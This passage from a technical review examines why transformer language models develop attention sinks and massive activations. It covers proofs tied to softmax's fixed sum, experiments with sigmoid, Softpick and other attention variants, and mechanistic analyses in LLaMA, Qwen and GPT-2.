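Ran-Milo notes that the proof works for any attention mechanism with two properties:

- The weights of each query sum to at least some positive constant.
- Adding a key never raises the weight of another key.

Sparsemax and entmax have both properties. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) explains that entmax gives zero weight to every logit below a threshold, which it chooses so that the weights sum to one. An extra key can't lower the threshold, so it can't increase the other weights. A head with entmax would therefore still need a sink for this task, which is further evidence that the fixed sum matters more than softmax's inability to produce exact zeros.

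A sink logit $b$ removes the lower limit on the sum. If $S=\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$ is the usual softmax denominator, the weights on real tokens now sum to

$$\frac{S}{e^{b}+S}.$$

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* treats "off-by-one" softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator, as the case $b=0$. With ten keys that each have a logit of −5, the attention weights then sum to 0.06. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* proves that lowering all the logits together reduces this sum without making any real token dominant.

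ReLU attention can do the task without a sink because all its weights can be zero. A query-controlled gate also removes the need for a sink, since it can shrink the whole output. A gate that depends only on the value vector does not help, because it gives every query the same reduced value, so the conflict between inactive positions and the trigger remains. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* found this difference in trained language models, where value-only gates left the sink in place and query-controlled mechanisms removed it.

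With clipped softmax, a head can output nothing by spreading its attention evenly, but only if enough tokens are visible. At Bondarenko and colleagues' setting of $\gamma=-0.03$, it needs at least 35. With fewer, at least one weight must exceed the cutoff below which weights are clipped to zero.

Position encodings can violate the property that adding a key never raises an existing key's weight. In most current models, the logit between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Inserting a token between them changes that distance and may raise the existing key's weight. Ran-Milo's models have no position encodings, and the original proof does not directly cover models that do.

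### Experiments with trained models

Ran-Milo trained small models on texts of 16 tokens, each represented by 16 numbers, and stopped training when the largest error in a batch of 128 texts fell below 0.01. Ran-Milo then tested the single-head softmax model on 1,000 texts with the trigger at position 8. At every non-trigger position, the model gave nearly all the weight to the first token, with almost no variation between texts. A ReLU model reached a similar accuracy with weights near zero on the first token.

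Ran-Milo also trained models with several heads and residual connections, which the theorems do not cover. In a model with two layers of two heads, all four heads formed strong sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads, each layer had at least one strong sink, but head 3 of layer 4 gave the first token almost no weight at any later position. The corresponding ReLU models had no sinks. The published attention patterns for these models each come from a single test text, so they do not show how often such exceptions occur.

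Ran-Milo presents the head without a sink as consistent with the theorem for deep models, which requires only one sink somewhere. But a layer with two heads can solve the task with no sink at all:

- Give the two heads opposite value maps, $V$ and $-V$, where $V$ copies every token except the first and maps the first to zero.
- At non-trigger positions, both heads spread their weight evenly over all visible tokens, so their outputs cancel exactly.
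- At the trigger, one head averages all tokens except the first. The other attends only to the first token and adds nothing, so the sum is the required average.

Softmax can come as close to this solution as desired, because each head only needs a large positive or negative logit for the first token at the trigger. The single-layer theorem does not exclude it, because each head's output at the other positions is nonzero and only their sum is zero. The sinks in the multi-head models are therefore evidence that training tends to find sinks, not that the task requires them. Ran-Milo concludes that, in practice, penalising attention to the first token may damage the no-op or move the sink elsewhere. That follows for a single head, but a multi-head layer can also implement the no-op by making its heads' outputs cancel.

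Training may favour sinks whether or not the task requires them. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model in which training drives each query's softmax weights towards the single token that best fits the target at the start of training. If that is the first token for every query, a sink forms.

### When a zero output implies a sink

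Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They object that Ran-Milo's proof assumes that any two tokens that can appear together in a text can also appear at positions 2 and 3. Their theorem does not need this assumption, and it allows for position embeddings.

They consider a head in a model that has reached the lowest possible training loss, including a penalty on large parameters, and assume that the first token's value is exactly zero. If a token attends only to the first token, the head's output there is obviously zero. The head must also write something elsewhere, because otherwise setting its matrices to zero would lower the penalty. The converse, that a zero output implies full attention to the first token, requires two conditions:

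- Over the training data, the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs.
- In each text, the inputs are either linearly independent or all on one side of a plane through the origin.

If the outputs span as many dimensions as the inputs, $V$ cannot map a non-zero combination of inputs to zero, so the head can output zero only if the weighted sum of the inputs other than the first token is zero. Positive weights cannot produce a zero sum from vectors that are independent or all on the same side, so these tokens must have zero weight. The second condition rules out pairs such as $v$ and $-v$, which could cancel.

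Súkeník and colleagues also use this reasoning to prove a stronger form of Ran-Milo's single-layer theorem. Once the error $\eta$ is small enough, every text and every non-trigger position satisfies

$$1-a_{i1}\le C\,\eta,$$

where $C$ depends only on $n$ and the content distribution. In this task the flags keep the tokens on one side. The trigger and ordinary flags of each token after the first add up to one, so in any weighted mixture they add up to the weight that the head did not give to the first token. The proof requires only non-negative weights that sum to one. It makes no assumption about added keys, and the weights can depend on position in any way.

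Súkeník and colleagues checked whether the conditions hold in pretrained models. They compared the first token's input vector with those of 256 other tokens in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, using 50 texts from each of four datasets. In the middle layers, no cosine similarity was above zero. The other tokens' vectors therefore point away from the first token's and lie on the same side of a plane.

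The condition on the outputs is more doubtful. Súkeník and colleagues report that it holds too, but their theory assumes a single head as wide as the model. In LLaMA2-7B, a head computes value vectors of 128 numbers from hidden states of 4,096, so its outputs span at most 128 dimensions and it must map most input directions to zero. Value vectors can then cancel even if the inputs are on one side of a plane. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a positive first number, but a head that uses only the second number produces the values 1 and −1, which cancel. The theorem therefore does not exclude cancellation in a real head.

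Heads like those in the theory are common, so the task is less artificial than it looks. Súkeník and colleagues counted heads that give at least 60 per cent of their attention weight to the first token and the previous token combined, with at least 10 per cent on each. These make up 16 per cent of heads in GPT-2, 13 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 per cent in Gemma 7B.

### Heads that attend to the current token instead

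A head can also avoid mixing information between tokens by having each token attend only to itself. It then processes each token separately, much as a feed-forward block does, and its output need not be zero. Súkeník and colleagues call this diagonal attention. They found that the share of heads placing at least 40 per cent of their attention weight on the diagonal is 6 per cent in GPT-2 medium, 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B. A head therefore doesn't need a sink if it only has to keep tokens separate and its output can be nonzero.

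One proposed explanation for the rarity of diagonal attention is that weight decay penalises it more than a sink. Suppose a text has $N$ orthogonal token vectors of length 1, and let $\kappa$ set the size of the logit gap. The combined query and key matrix needs only one non-zero singular value, $\kappa\sqrt{N}$, to send every token's attention to the first token. To make each token attend to itself, it needs $N$ singular values, each equal to $\kappa$. Weight decay in effect penalises the sum of these values, which for 1,024 tokens is $32\kappa$ for the sink and $1{,}024\kappa$ for the diagonal.

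Real token vectors are not all at right angles, but Súkeník and colleagues prove that a sink can still have a smaller parameter penalty under weaker assumptions. They also trained single blocks to copy the preceding token at some positions and to process the current token alone at others. Beyond 100 tokens, the parameter penalty grew roughly as $N^{0.94}$ with diagonal attention and as $N^{0.09}$ with a sink. Weight decay can only be part of the explanation, because the model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained without it still had sinks in many heads.

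## What happens when attention weights need not sum to one

If the fixed sum causes sinks, a language model whose attention weights can sum to any amount should not develop them. Several groups have tested this by replacing softmax with another function of the same logits.

### An early case against the constraint

Doubts about softmax predate most research on attention sinks. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, objected that softmax confines a head's weights to the probability simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The head's output is therefore a weighted average of its value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them.

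A single weighted average whose weights sum to one cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If both inputs are 0, the output is the value vector of 0 whatever the weights are, and if both are 1, it is the value vector of 1. Exclusive or is false in both cases, so the two vectors must be equal. But then every weighted average of them is that same vector, so the output cannot change when the inputs differ. Models with several heads and layers do not have this limit.

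Richter and Wattenhofer proposed standardising the logits instead:

$$a_{ij} = g\,\frac{s_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + b$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits for query $i$, and $g$ and $b$ are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0. The weights can be negative, and at the start of training they sum to zero. In one synthetic task, models had to point to the smallest, first or largest number in a list of 128, depending on the list. Every design learned this at some settings, but the softmax models learned it over a narrower range of learning rates and model sizes.

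This replacement swaps one constraint for another, so it would not cleanly test the causal claim. With $n$ visible keys, the squared weights always sum to $n(g^2+b^2)$, so a head cannot make all its weights small for one query and large for another.

### Sigmoid attention with and without normalisation

Gu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They wrote attention in a general form,

$$o_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i} f(s_{ij})\,v_j,$$

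where softmax is the case in which $f$ is the exponential and $Z_i$ is the sum of all the $f(s_{ij})$. Setting $Z_i = 1$ removes the fixed sum. The exponential tends to explode without normalisation, so they replaced it with the sigmoid, $f(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. A sigmoid head can give every token a weight near zero, and changing one token's logit leaves the other weights as they were.

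They trained LLaMA-style models of about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 5 billion tokens:

| Function | Divided by | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Sum | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Nothing | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | Nothing | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| The logit itself | Nothing | 0.00% | 3.99 |
| Logit from a small network | Nothing | 0.74% | 3.91 |
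| Logit from a small network | Size of the sum, if above 1 | 0.19% | 3.85 |

ELU plus one equals $e^s$ for negative logits and $s+1$ for positive ones. In the last two rows, a small network transforms queries and keys before the dot product.

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the attention weights are divided by their sum. Sinks almost disappear without this division but return when it is applied, in more heads than under softmax, so they do not depend on the exponential. ELU plus one failed to train when divided by its sum, so the sigmoid models are the only pair that isolates the effect of the division. A normalised form of linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a product of transformed queries and keys, had a sink rate of 53.65 per cent. Massive activations also appeared in models whose weights were non-negative and summed to one, but not in those whose weights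 were independent of each other.

The last row has no sinks even though it has a normaliser. This normaliser leaves the weights unchanged when they sum to between −1 and 1, so the head can still write nothing. The weights can also be negative, which makes cancellation easier.

Sinks need a different measure when attention weights have no fixed sum. For the measurement only, Gu and colleagues divided each weight by the total for its query, using absolute values where weights could be negative. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.01 and all others far less would then count as having a sink, even though its output is almost zero. The low ratios therefore mean that few heads give the first token even a relatively large weight.

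The result also holds across training settings. In the softmax model, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink ratio to 41 per cent. The sigmoid model's ratio at that setting was 0.18 per cent, and it stayed below 1 per cent at every learning rate and weight decay that Gu and colleagues tried. At 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 45.11 per cent for softmax and 2.46 per cent for sigmoid. The sigmoid model also had no massive activations, though its loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 against 3.07. Both models remained stable when fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations.

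An and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, training it with sigmoid attention on about 2 billion tokens. Their plots show no outliers. They take this as further evidence that softmax normalisation is a primary cause of outliers, though this result comes from one small model, and they give no sink ratio for it.

### Changing the sum without freeing it

A low sink ratio does not by itself show that a head has escaped the constraint. Gu and colleagues also multiplied all softmax weights by a constant $\alpha$, so that they summed to $\alpha$ instead of one:

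| Sum of weights ($\alpha$) | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.10% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.2 | 9.41% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 3.59% | 3.76 |
| 0.05 | 4.53% | 3.78 |

The constraint is as strict at 0.1 as at 1, because the total still cannot fall when the head's output isn't needed. Gu and colleagues show that the change is equivalent to starting the output matrix at $\alpha$ times its usual size and training it at $\alpha$ times the usual learning rate, with two other optimiser settings adjusted to match. Scale and learning rate alone can therefore remove most sinks by this measure. A softmax model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate for four times as many steps had a sink ratio of 6.29 per cent and a lower loss of 3.67.

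The sigmoid result is probably not another effect of scale. When all logits are near zero, as they usually are at the start of training, an unnormalised sigmoid gives every token a weight of about 0.5, so the weights over 2,048 tokens sum to about 1,024. In the experiments with $\alpha$, larger sums went with more sinks, so the larger initial output should have favoured sinks if it had any effect. This is an extrapolation, since those experiments only tested sums up to 2.

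Another set of experiments used the normaliser

$$Z_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} f(s_{ij})^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is above 1, the weights sum to at least one. Sigmoid models with this normaliser trained well and still had strong massive activations, while softmax models with $p$ of 2, 3 or 4 diverged. When $p$ is below 1, the weights sum to at most one, and the total can fall to $n^{1-1/p}$ if the head spreads its attention evenly. With $p = 1/2$ and 1,000 keys, that is 0.001. Setting $p$ below 1 in softmax models reduced massive activations, but less than removing the normalisation from sigmoid attention did. These results fit the causal claim, since massive activations shrank only where a head could lower its total weight below one.

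### Making sigmoid attention stable

The large initial sum can also make sigmoid attention hard to train. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues trained a one-layer language model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Sigmoid attention did worse than softmax with sinusoidal or rotary position encodings, and they attribute this to the size of the attention output early in training.

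Their main remedy is a bias inside the sigmoid:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{ij}+b)}},\qquad b = -\ln n$$

Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to one. Adding a bias $b = -\ln n$ to each logit, where $n$ is the number of tokens, turns a logit of zero into a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so the weights start with a sum of about one. For 4,096 tokens, $b$ is about −8.3. In a one-layer model with rotary encodings, a bias of −10 worked. Two alternatives to this bias are ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers the logits of distant tokens, and an extra normalisation layer. With suitable adjustments, sigmoid attention matched softmax attention in language, vision and speech.

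The bias sets only the starting total of the attention weights. The logits can still raise or lower that total for each query, so the weights still need not sum to one. Gu and colleagues trained their sigmoid models without a bias, which may explain the slightly higher loss at 1 billion parameters.

### From ReLU to Softpick

Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU attention in their copying task. The one-layer model learned the task within about 200 steps, but the first token's logit did not grow and its value vector did not shrink. A three-layer version also had no extreme hidden states. Guo and colleagues explain these results by a feedback loop in softmax models, where attention moves towards tokens with small value vectors and the heavy attention then shrinks those vectors further. ReLU attention lacks the first part of this loop. They did not test ReLU attention on natural language.

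Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, brought a related idea to language models:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}}-1,\;0)}{\sum_{m\le i}\lvert e^{s_{im}}-1\rvert}$$

A key with a negative logit gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator. The weights therefore sum to less than one whenever some logits are negative, and to zero when none is positive. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

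They trained models on 52 billion tokens at 340 million parameters and on 104 billion tokens at 1.8 billion. LAMBADA, one of their tests, asks for the last word of a passage:

| | 340M, softmax | 340M, Softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, Softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink ratio | 63.4% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |

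The sink ratio of zero may miss some sinks, because Zuhri and colleagues applied the usual threshold of 0.3 to the raw weights, without converting them to shares as Gu and colleagues did. A Softpick head with a total weight of 0.1, all of it on the first token, would not count as having a sink. The activations are better evidence. In the 340-million-parameter model, the largest absolute value fell from 240 to 45, and the remaining peak was in the last layer.

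A variant called rectified-only softmax tests the effect of exact zeros while keeping the sum of the weights at one. It gives tokens with negative logits zero weight and applies ordinary softmax to the rest. In short training runs at 340 million parameters, 61 per cent of its weights were exactly zero. But its sink ratio was still 25.6 per cent, compared with 34.9 per cent for softmax, and its largest activation was 312, compared with 271 for softmax. Softpick had no sinks in the same test, and its largest activation was 59. As with clipped softmax in BERT, being able to give individual tokens zero weight was not enough.

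### Why Softpick falls behind in larger models

Zuhri and colleagues offer two explanations for Softpick's weaker results at 1.8 billion parameters. One is "underscoring", where relevant tokens receive too little weight in long texts. Suppose one key has a logit of 2 and 1,000 others have a logit of −5. Softmax gives the first key a weight of 0.52, because each of the others adds only 0.007 to the denominator. In Softpick each of the others adds 0.99, so the first key's weight is only 0.006. It would need a logit of about 6.9 to reach a weight of one half.

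The other explanation is that some heads stop working. Zuhri and colleagues count a head as dead if its output is practically zero for at least 95 per cent of tokens. At the end of training, 9 per cent of heads in the smaller model and 21 per cent in the larger one were dead. Switching these heads off raised the smaller model's perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4, so some of them must have mattered for the few tokens on which they were active. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5, which suggests that about a fifth of its heads were nearly useless.

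An obvious cure for underscoring is to leave the negative logits out of the denominator. Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, tried this and found that the model could not learn. They split the denominator into

$$D^+ = \sum_{s_{im}>0}(e^{s_{im}}-1),\qquad D^- = \sum_{s_{im}<0}(1-e^{s_{im}}).$$

At the start of training, logits are scattered around zero, so for some queries every logit is negative and $D^+$ is zero. For others, $D^+$ is tiny, and dividing by it produced gradient norms above $10^{12}$. Sood and colleagues found such queries in all 12 layers of a model with 130 million parameters. The model's loss stayed at the level of random guessing.

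Partial fixes also failed. Models that kept 11 or 30 per cent of $D^-$ diverged within 1,000 steps. A 230-million-parameter model with a minimum value for the denominator began to learn, but its loss fluctuated around 4, compared with 2.75 for stable versions. Ordinary Softpick did train from scratch, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Softpick Fails at Initialization*, because the $D^-$ term that weakens its attention in long texts also keeps it stable.

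One modification that did work keeps the full denominator when computing the output but ignores $D^-$ when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, this version had 23 dead heads, against 29 for Softpick. It also always found a number hidden in a text of about 1,024 tokens, whereas Softpick never did.

Sood and colleagues consider this failure consistent with underscoring, because their smaller Softpick model succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases. But they trained only one model of each kind and size. Zuhri and colleagues' 340-million-parameter model also found such numbers in 91 per cent of texts of about 2,000 tokens, so the failure does not follow from model size alone.

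### What else changes along with the sum

Replacing softmax also changes how a head learns. Under softmax, the gradient for the sink's logit depends on how the sink's value vector differs from the average of the others. Under sigmoid attention, it depends on the sink's value vector alone:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{sink}}} = a(1-a)\; g\cdot v_{\text{sink}}$$

If $v_{\text{sink}}$ is zero, training with softmax attention still raises the sink's logit whenever the other tokens' contribution increases the loss. With sigmoid attention, the gradient for the sink's logit is zero, so training does not directly push attention towards the sink. Instead, it lowers the logits of the harmful tokens individually.

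This difference comes from dividing by the sum, so the sigmoid experiments cannot separate its effect from that of letting the sum vary. Softpick provides some evidence that letting the sum vary matters by itself. Its weights still share a denominator, so raising the logit of an empty token can still reduce the influence of the others, yet models that use softpick develop neither strong sinks nor massive activations of the usual size. But softpick also differs from softmax in other ways. For example, when all logits for a query are negative, the gradient through that query's weights is exactly zero.

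Sigmoid attention also differs from softmax attention in how strongly its output can react to small changes in the input. Ramapuram and colleagues prove that if all input vectors have length at most $R$, this sensitivity grows at most in proportion to $R^2$ for sigmoid attention with their bias. For softmax, the worst case grows at least as fast as $R^2e^{cR^2}$ for some positive constant $c$. Typical sensitivity is probably much lower than the worst case for both.

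Even if the fixed sum causes attention sinks, the experiments don't show why removing it would make them disappear. With non-negative weights, a head's output is its total weight multiplied by a weighted average of value vectors. The total is always one under softmax but varies with the input under sigmoid attention or Softpick, so the head can scale its output as well as output nothing. Sinks could disappear because the head no longer has to put unused weight somewhere, or because it no longer has to use a sink to regulate the size of its output.

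## How large activations build the dominant token

A token can absorb a head's unused weight only if its key matches almost every query, whatever the text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen models, an early feed-forward block gives the first token a few enormous values. Normalisation then makes the token's vector nearly the same in every text, and many heads learn to give that vector a high logit.

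### Why the first token is different

The first token can attend only to itself, so at that position the attention block adds

$$\sum_n W_O^{(n)} W_V^{(n)} x_1$$

to the residual stream. This is a fixed linear map, with the same matrix in every text. At later positions the output also depends on the other tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that the fixed map turns almost any first token towards one particular direction, which a later block amplifies. The few tokens that do not develop massive activations in first position are mainly rare characters, whose embeddings have barely moved from their initial values.

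Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this step by forcing the 16th token of a text to attend only to itself in every layer. They used 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens without a start-of-text token, and measured the share of heads with a sink at position 16:

| Model | Normal attention | Forced self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
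| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The 16th token also developed massive activations. By contrast, giving the first token's key the rotary encoding of a later position hardly weakened the normal sink. Mistral-7B probably responds less because its sink depends on the start-of-text token. Removing that token reduces the share of its heads with a sink at the first position from 98 per cent to 3 per cent.

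Kiya and colleagues suggest that massive activations depend on a position receiving a single value vector instead of a mixture. This would explain why every copy can develop massive activations in a text that repeats one token, since the average of identical value vectors is that same vector. When they inserted one different token near the start, the massive activations subsided at the positions after it. The effect was consistent in three of the five models and less reliable in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

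### How an early block amplifies one direction

In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 produces the massive activations. In Qwen3-8B, it is the block of layer 7. For tokens that develop massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, the SiLU function leaves its input almost unchanged, so the block roughly multiplies two linear functions of $x$. Each output dimension $k$ is then a quadratic form:

$$y_k \approx x^\top S_k\,x,\qquad S_k = \tfrac12\big(U_k + U_k^\top\big),\qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

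Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, written as column vectors. For the few dimensions that develop massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the rest. If $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, then

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

The second form holds because RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$. For a vector in a random direction, $d\cos^2\theta$ averages 1. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a cosine of 0.5, it is 1,024. The same weights can therefore produce an output a thousand times larger for one token than for another.

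The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected dimensions. This explains why they become large together, and why their ratios, which depend on the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, hardly vary between tokens.

The assumption about SiLU does not hold in most other models. Mao and colleagues compared the function's input and output for first tokens. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B. They propose a version that does not need the assumption. Suppose one entry $c$ of the block's input has a large value $z$. SiLU then passes on the units for which $g_{ic}z$ is positive and suppresses the others, so

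$$y \approx z^2 \sum_{i:\;g_{ic}z>0} g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The growth is still quadratic, but only some of the units contribute. In LLaMA-3.2-1B the entry is number 894. It averages 8.8 for the first token, and a single column of $W_{\text{down}}$ dominates the sum. Mao and colleagues also gave this block random inputs. It produced massive activations when they put the largest value in entry 894, but not when they put it in entry 0 or 1742.

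However, entry 894 cannot be the whole trigger. Mao and colleagues set it to various values for the first token of ten sentences and measured attention to that token in the next layer. The average attention weight was 0.89 with the entry unchanged and stayed there for values down to −2.5. It fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Setting the entry to zero therefore left the sink intact, so the amplification does not require a large positive value there, and other entries must contribute too. A strongly negative value can still block the amplification.

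The learned gains of RMSNorm also help produce massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, where these activations first appear in layer 7. Before that layer's feed-forward block, the gains enlarge the first token's vector much more than those of other tokens, because its large entries lie in dimensions with large gains. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activations and that the gains regulate their size.

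### What normalisation does to a huge value

A massive activation stays in the residual stream until another block cancels it. In the middle layers, the blocks change the affected dimensions by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activation itself.

An example with four dimensions, ignoring the learned gains, shows what RMSNorm does to such a value before later blocks read it. The second and third tokens each have one huge value:

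| Hidden state | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, −2, 1) | (0.756, 0.756, −1.512, 0.756) |
| (1000, 1, −2, 1) | (2.000, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002) |
| (500, −1, 3, 2) | (2.000, −0.004, 0.012, 0.008) |

The second and third hidden states differ in every entry, but their normalised versions are almost identical. RMSNorm rescales each vector to length $\sqrt4 = 2$, and the huge value accounts for nearly all of that length, so the other entries end up close to zero. When tokens have several massive activations in fixed ratios, their normalised vectors are also nearly the same. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 after the amplifying block, although they differed before it.

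Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B this is the feed-forward block of layer 31, and in Qwen3-14B it is the attention block of the last layer. If the massive activations remained, the final normalisation would give all the tokens that have them nearly the same vector, and the model would make nearly the same prediction after each.

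### From a constant vector to a high logit

If $C$ is the set of dimensions with massive activations, the sink token's key is approximately

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx \sum_{c\in C} x_c\, W_K^{(:,c)},$$

where $W_K^{(:,c)}$ is column $c$ of the key matrix. Only a few columns matter, so each head has nearly the same sink key in every text. The head can then learn queries that match this key. The same reasoning applies to the value vector. A head can make the sink's value small by keeping a few columns of $W_V$ small, with little effect on how it reads other tokens. This is how a token with an enormous hidden state can contribute almost nothing.

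According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, the queries in a sink head lie closer to the sink key than to the other keys. They illustrate this with two-dimensional t-SNE maps of one sink head and one other head, but t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances.

An intervention in GPT-2 small gives more direct evidence. In this model, dimension 447 of the first token reaches about 3,000. Adding 0.1 to that dimension after normalisation raised attention to the first token in 99.9 per cent of cases in layers 4 to 11, counting every head and later position. Lowering it had the opposite effect. The change adds

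$$\frac{0.1\; q_i\cdot W_K^{(:,447)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

to the first token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, so nearly every query must have a positive dot product with that column. The test used one short prompt. It establishes the direction of the effect, but not how much of the sink depends on this dimension.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured that dependence. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and a learned bias $b$ to each query. The bias contributes $b\cdot W_K x_j$ to the dot product for token $j$, whatever the query token is. Over 300 texts of 40 tokens, the average attention weight on the first token changed as follows:

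| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Three key columns for massive activations set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key columns set to zero | 0.563 |

The first token's position therefore creates the sink in GPT-2, and its three massive activations account for only about a third of the attention. Llama models have no learned position vectors and no query bias, so the same circuit cannot produce their sinks.

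The importance of massive activations also varies between models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) replaced the three largest dimensions with zero or a typical value throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while attention to the current and preceding tokens barely changed. Average attention to the first token stayed at 0.55 in GPT-2 and rose from 0.64 to 0.71 in Pythia-410m.

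Li removed the largest values from the hidden state before normalisation, which enlarged all the others and may have been enough to restore the sink. This could explain why Li's result for GPT-2 seems to conflict with the effect of removing the three key columns. Both results are compatible with the 99.9 per cent figure, which concerns a very small change. Li used only eight texts, and the intervention severely damaged the predictions of all three models.

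### Why full stops and newlines join in

Attention applies a fixed linear map to the first token, but not automatically to full stops and newlines, because they can attend to earlier tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in many early-layer heads, full stops and newlines still attend mainly to themselves. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's learned gains, so their vectors are unusually long after the gains are applied. The long vectors lead to high logits between a token's own query and key. Attention then adds roughly the same vector in every context, and the token moves towards the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies.

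This explanation does not account for why, in LLaMA2-7B, usually only the first full stop or newline develops massive activations, even though later ones have the same embedding. Kiya and colleagues show experimentally that forced self-attention can create a sink in the middle of a text, but leave open whether natural sinks there arise in the same way.

### The same chain, starting from the weights

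An and colleagues describe the sequence as weight outliers, then activation outliers, then attention outliers. In layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, large weights in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ produce extreme responses in a few intermediate units. Large weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ pass these on to dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream. In layer 3, the affected tokens' keys line up with the queries in dimensions 58 and 122, which raises those tokens' logits.

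The same weights process every token, so large weights alone cannot explain why only one or two tokens have massive activations. The weights trigger the amplification only when a token's vector points in the right direction, and self-attention moves the first token's vector into that direction.

An and colleagues describe the order in which the model computes, not the order in which its parts developed during training. Layer 2 runs before layer 3, but training may have enlarged the weights in layer 2 because heads in later layers needed a sink. The circuit is therefore compatible with softmax being the original cause, but is not evidence that it was.

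### Whether softmax is enough to cause massive activations

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, to find out which parts of the architecture matter. The baseline has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 dimensions. They report training on 100 billion tokens of web text, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) amount to 10 billion.

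All the models below use softmax. The sink ratio has the usual threshold and text length, but counts a sink on any token in the first half of the text:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, normalising only query and key inputs | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
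| GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it enters the residual stream, so no single block can add an enormous value. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with an S-shaped function that acts on each entry separately, so a huge entry has no effect on the others and cannot produce a nearly constant vector. Models with either design still have sinks and predict text slightly better than the baseline.

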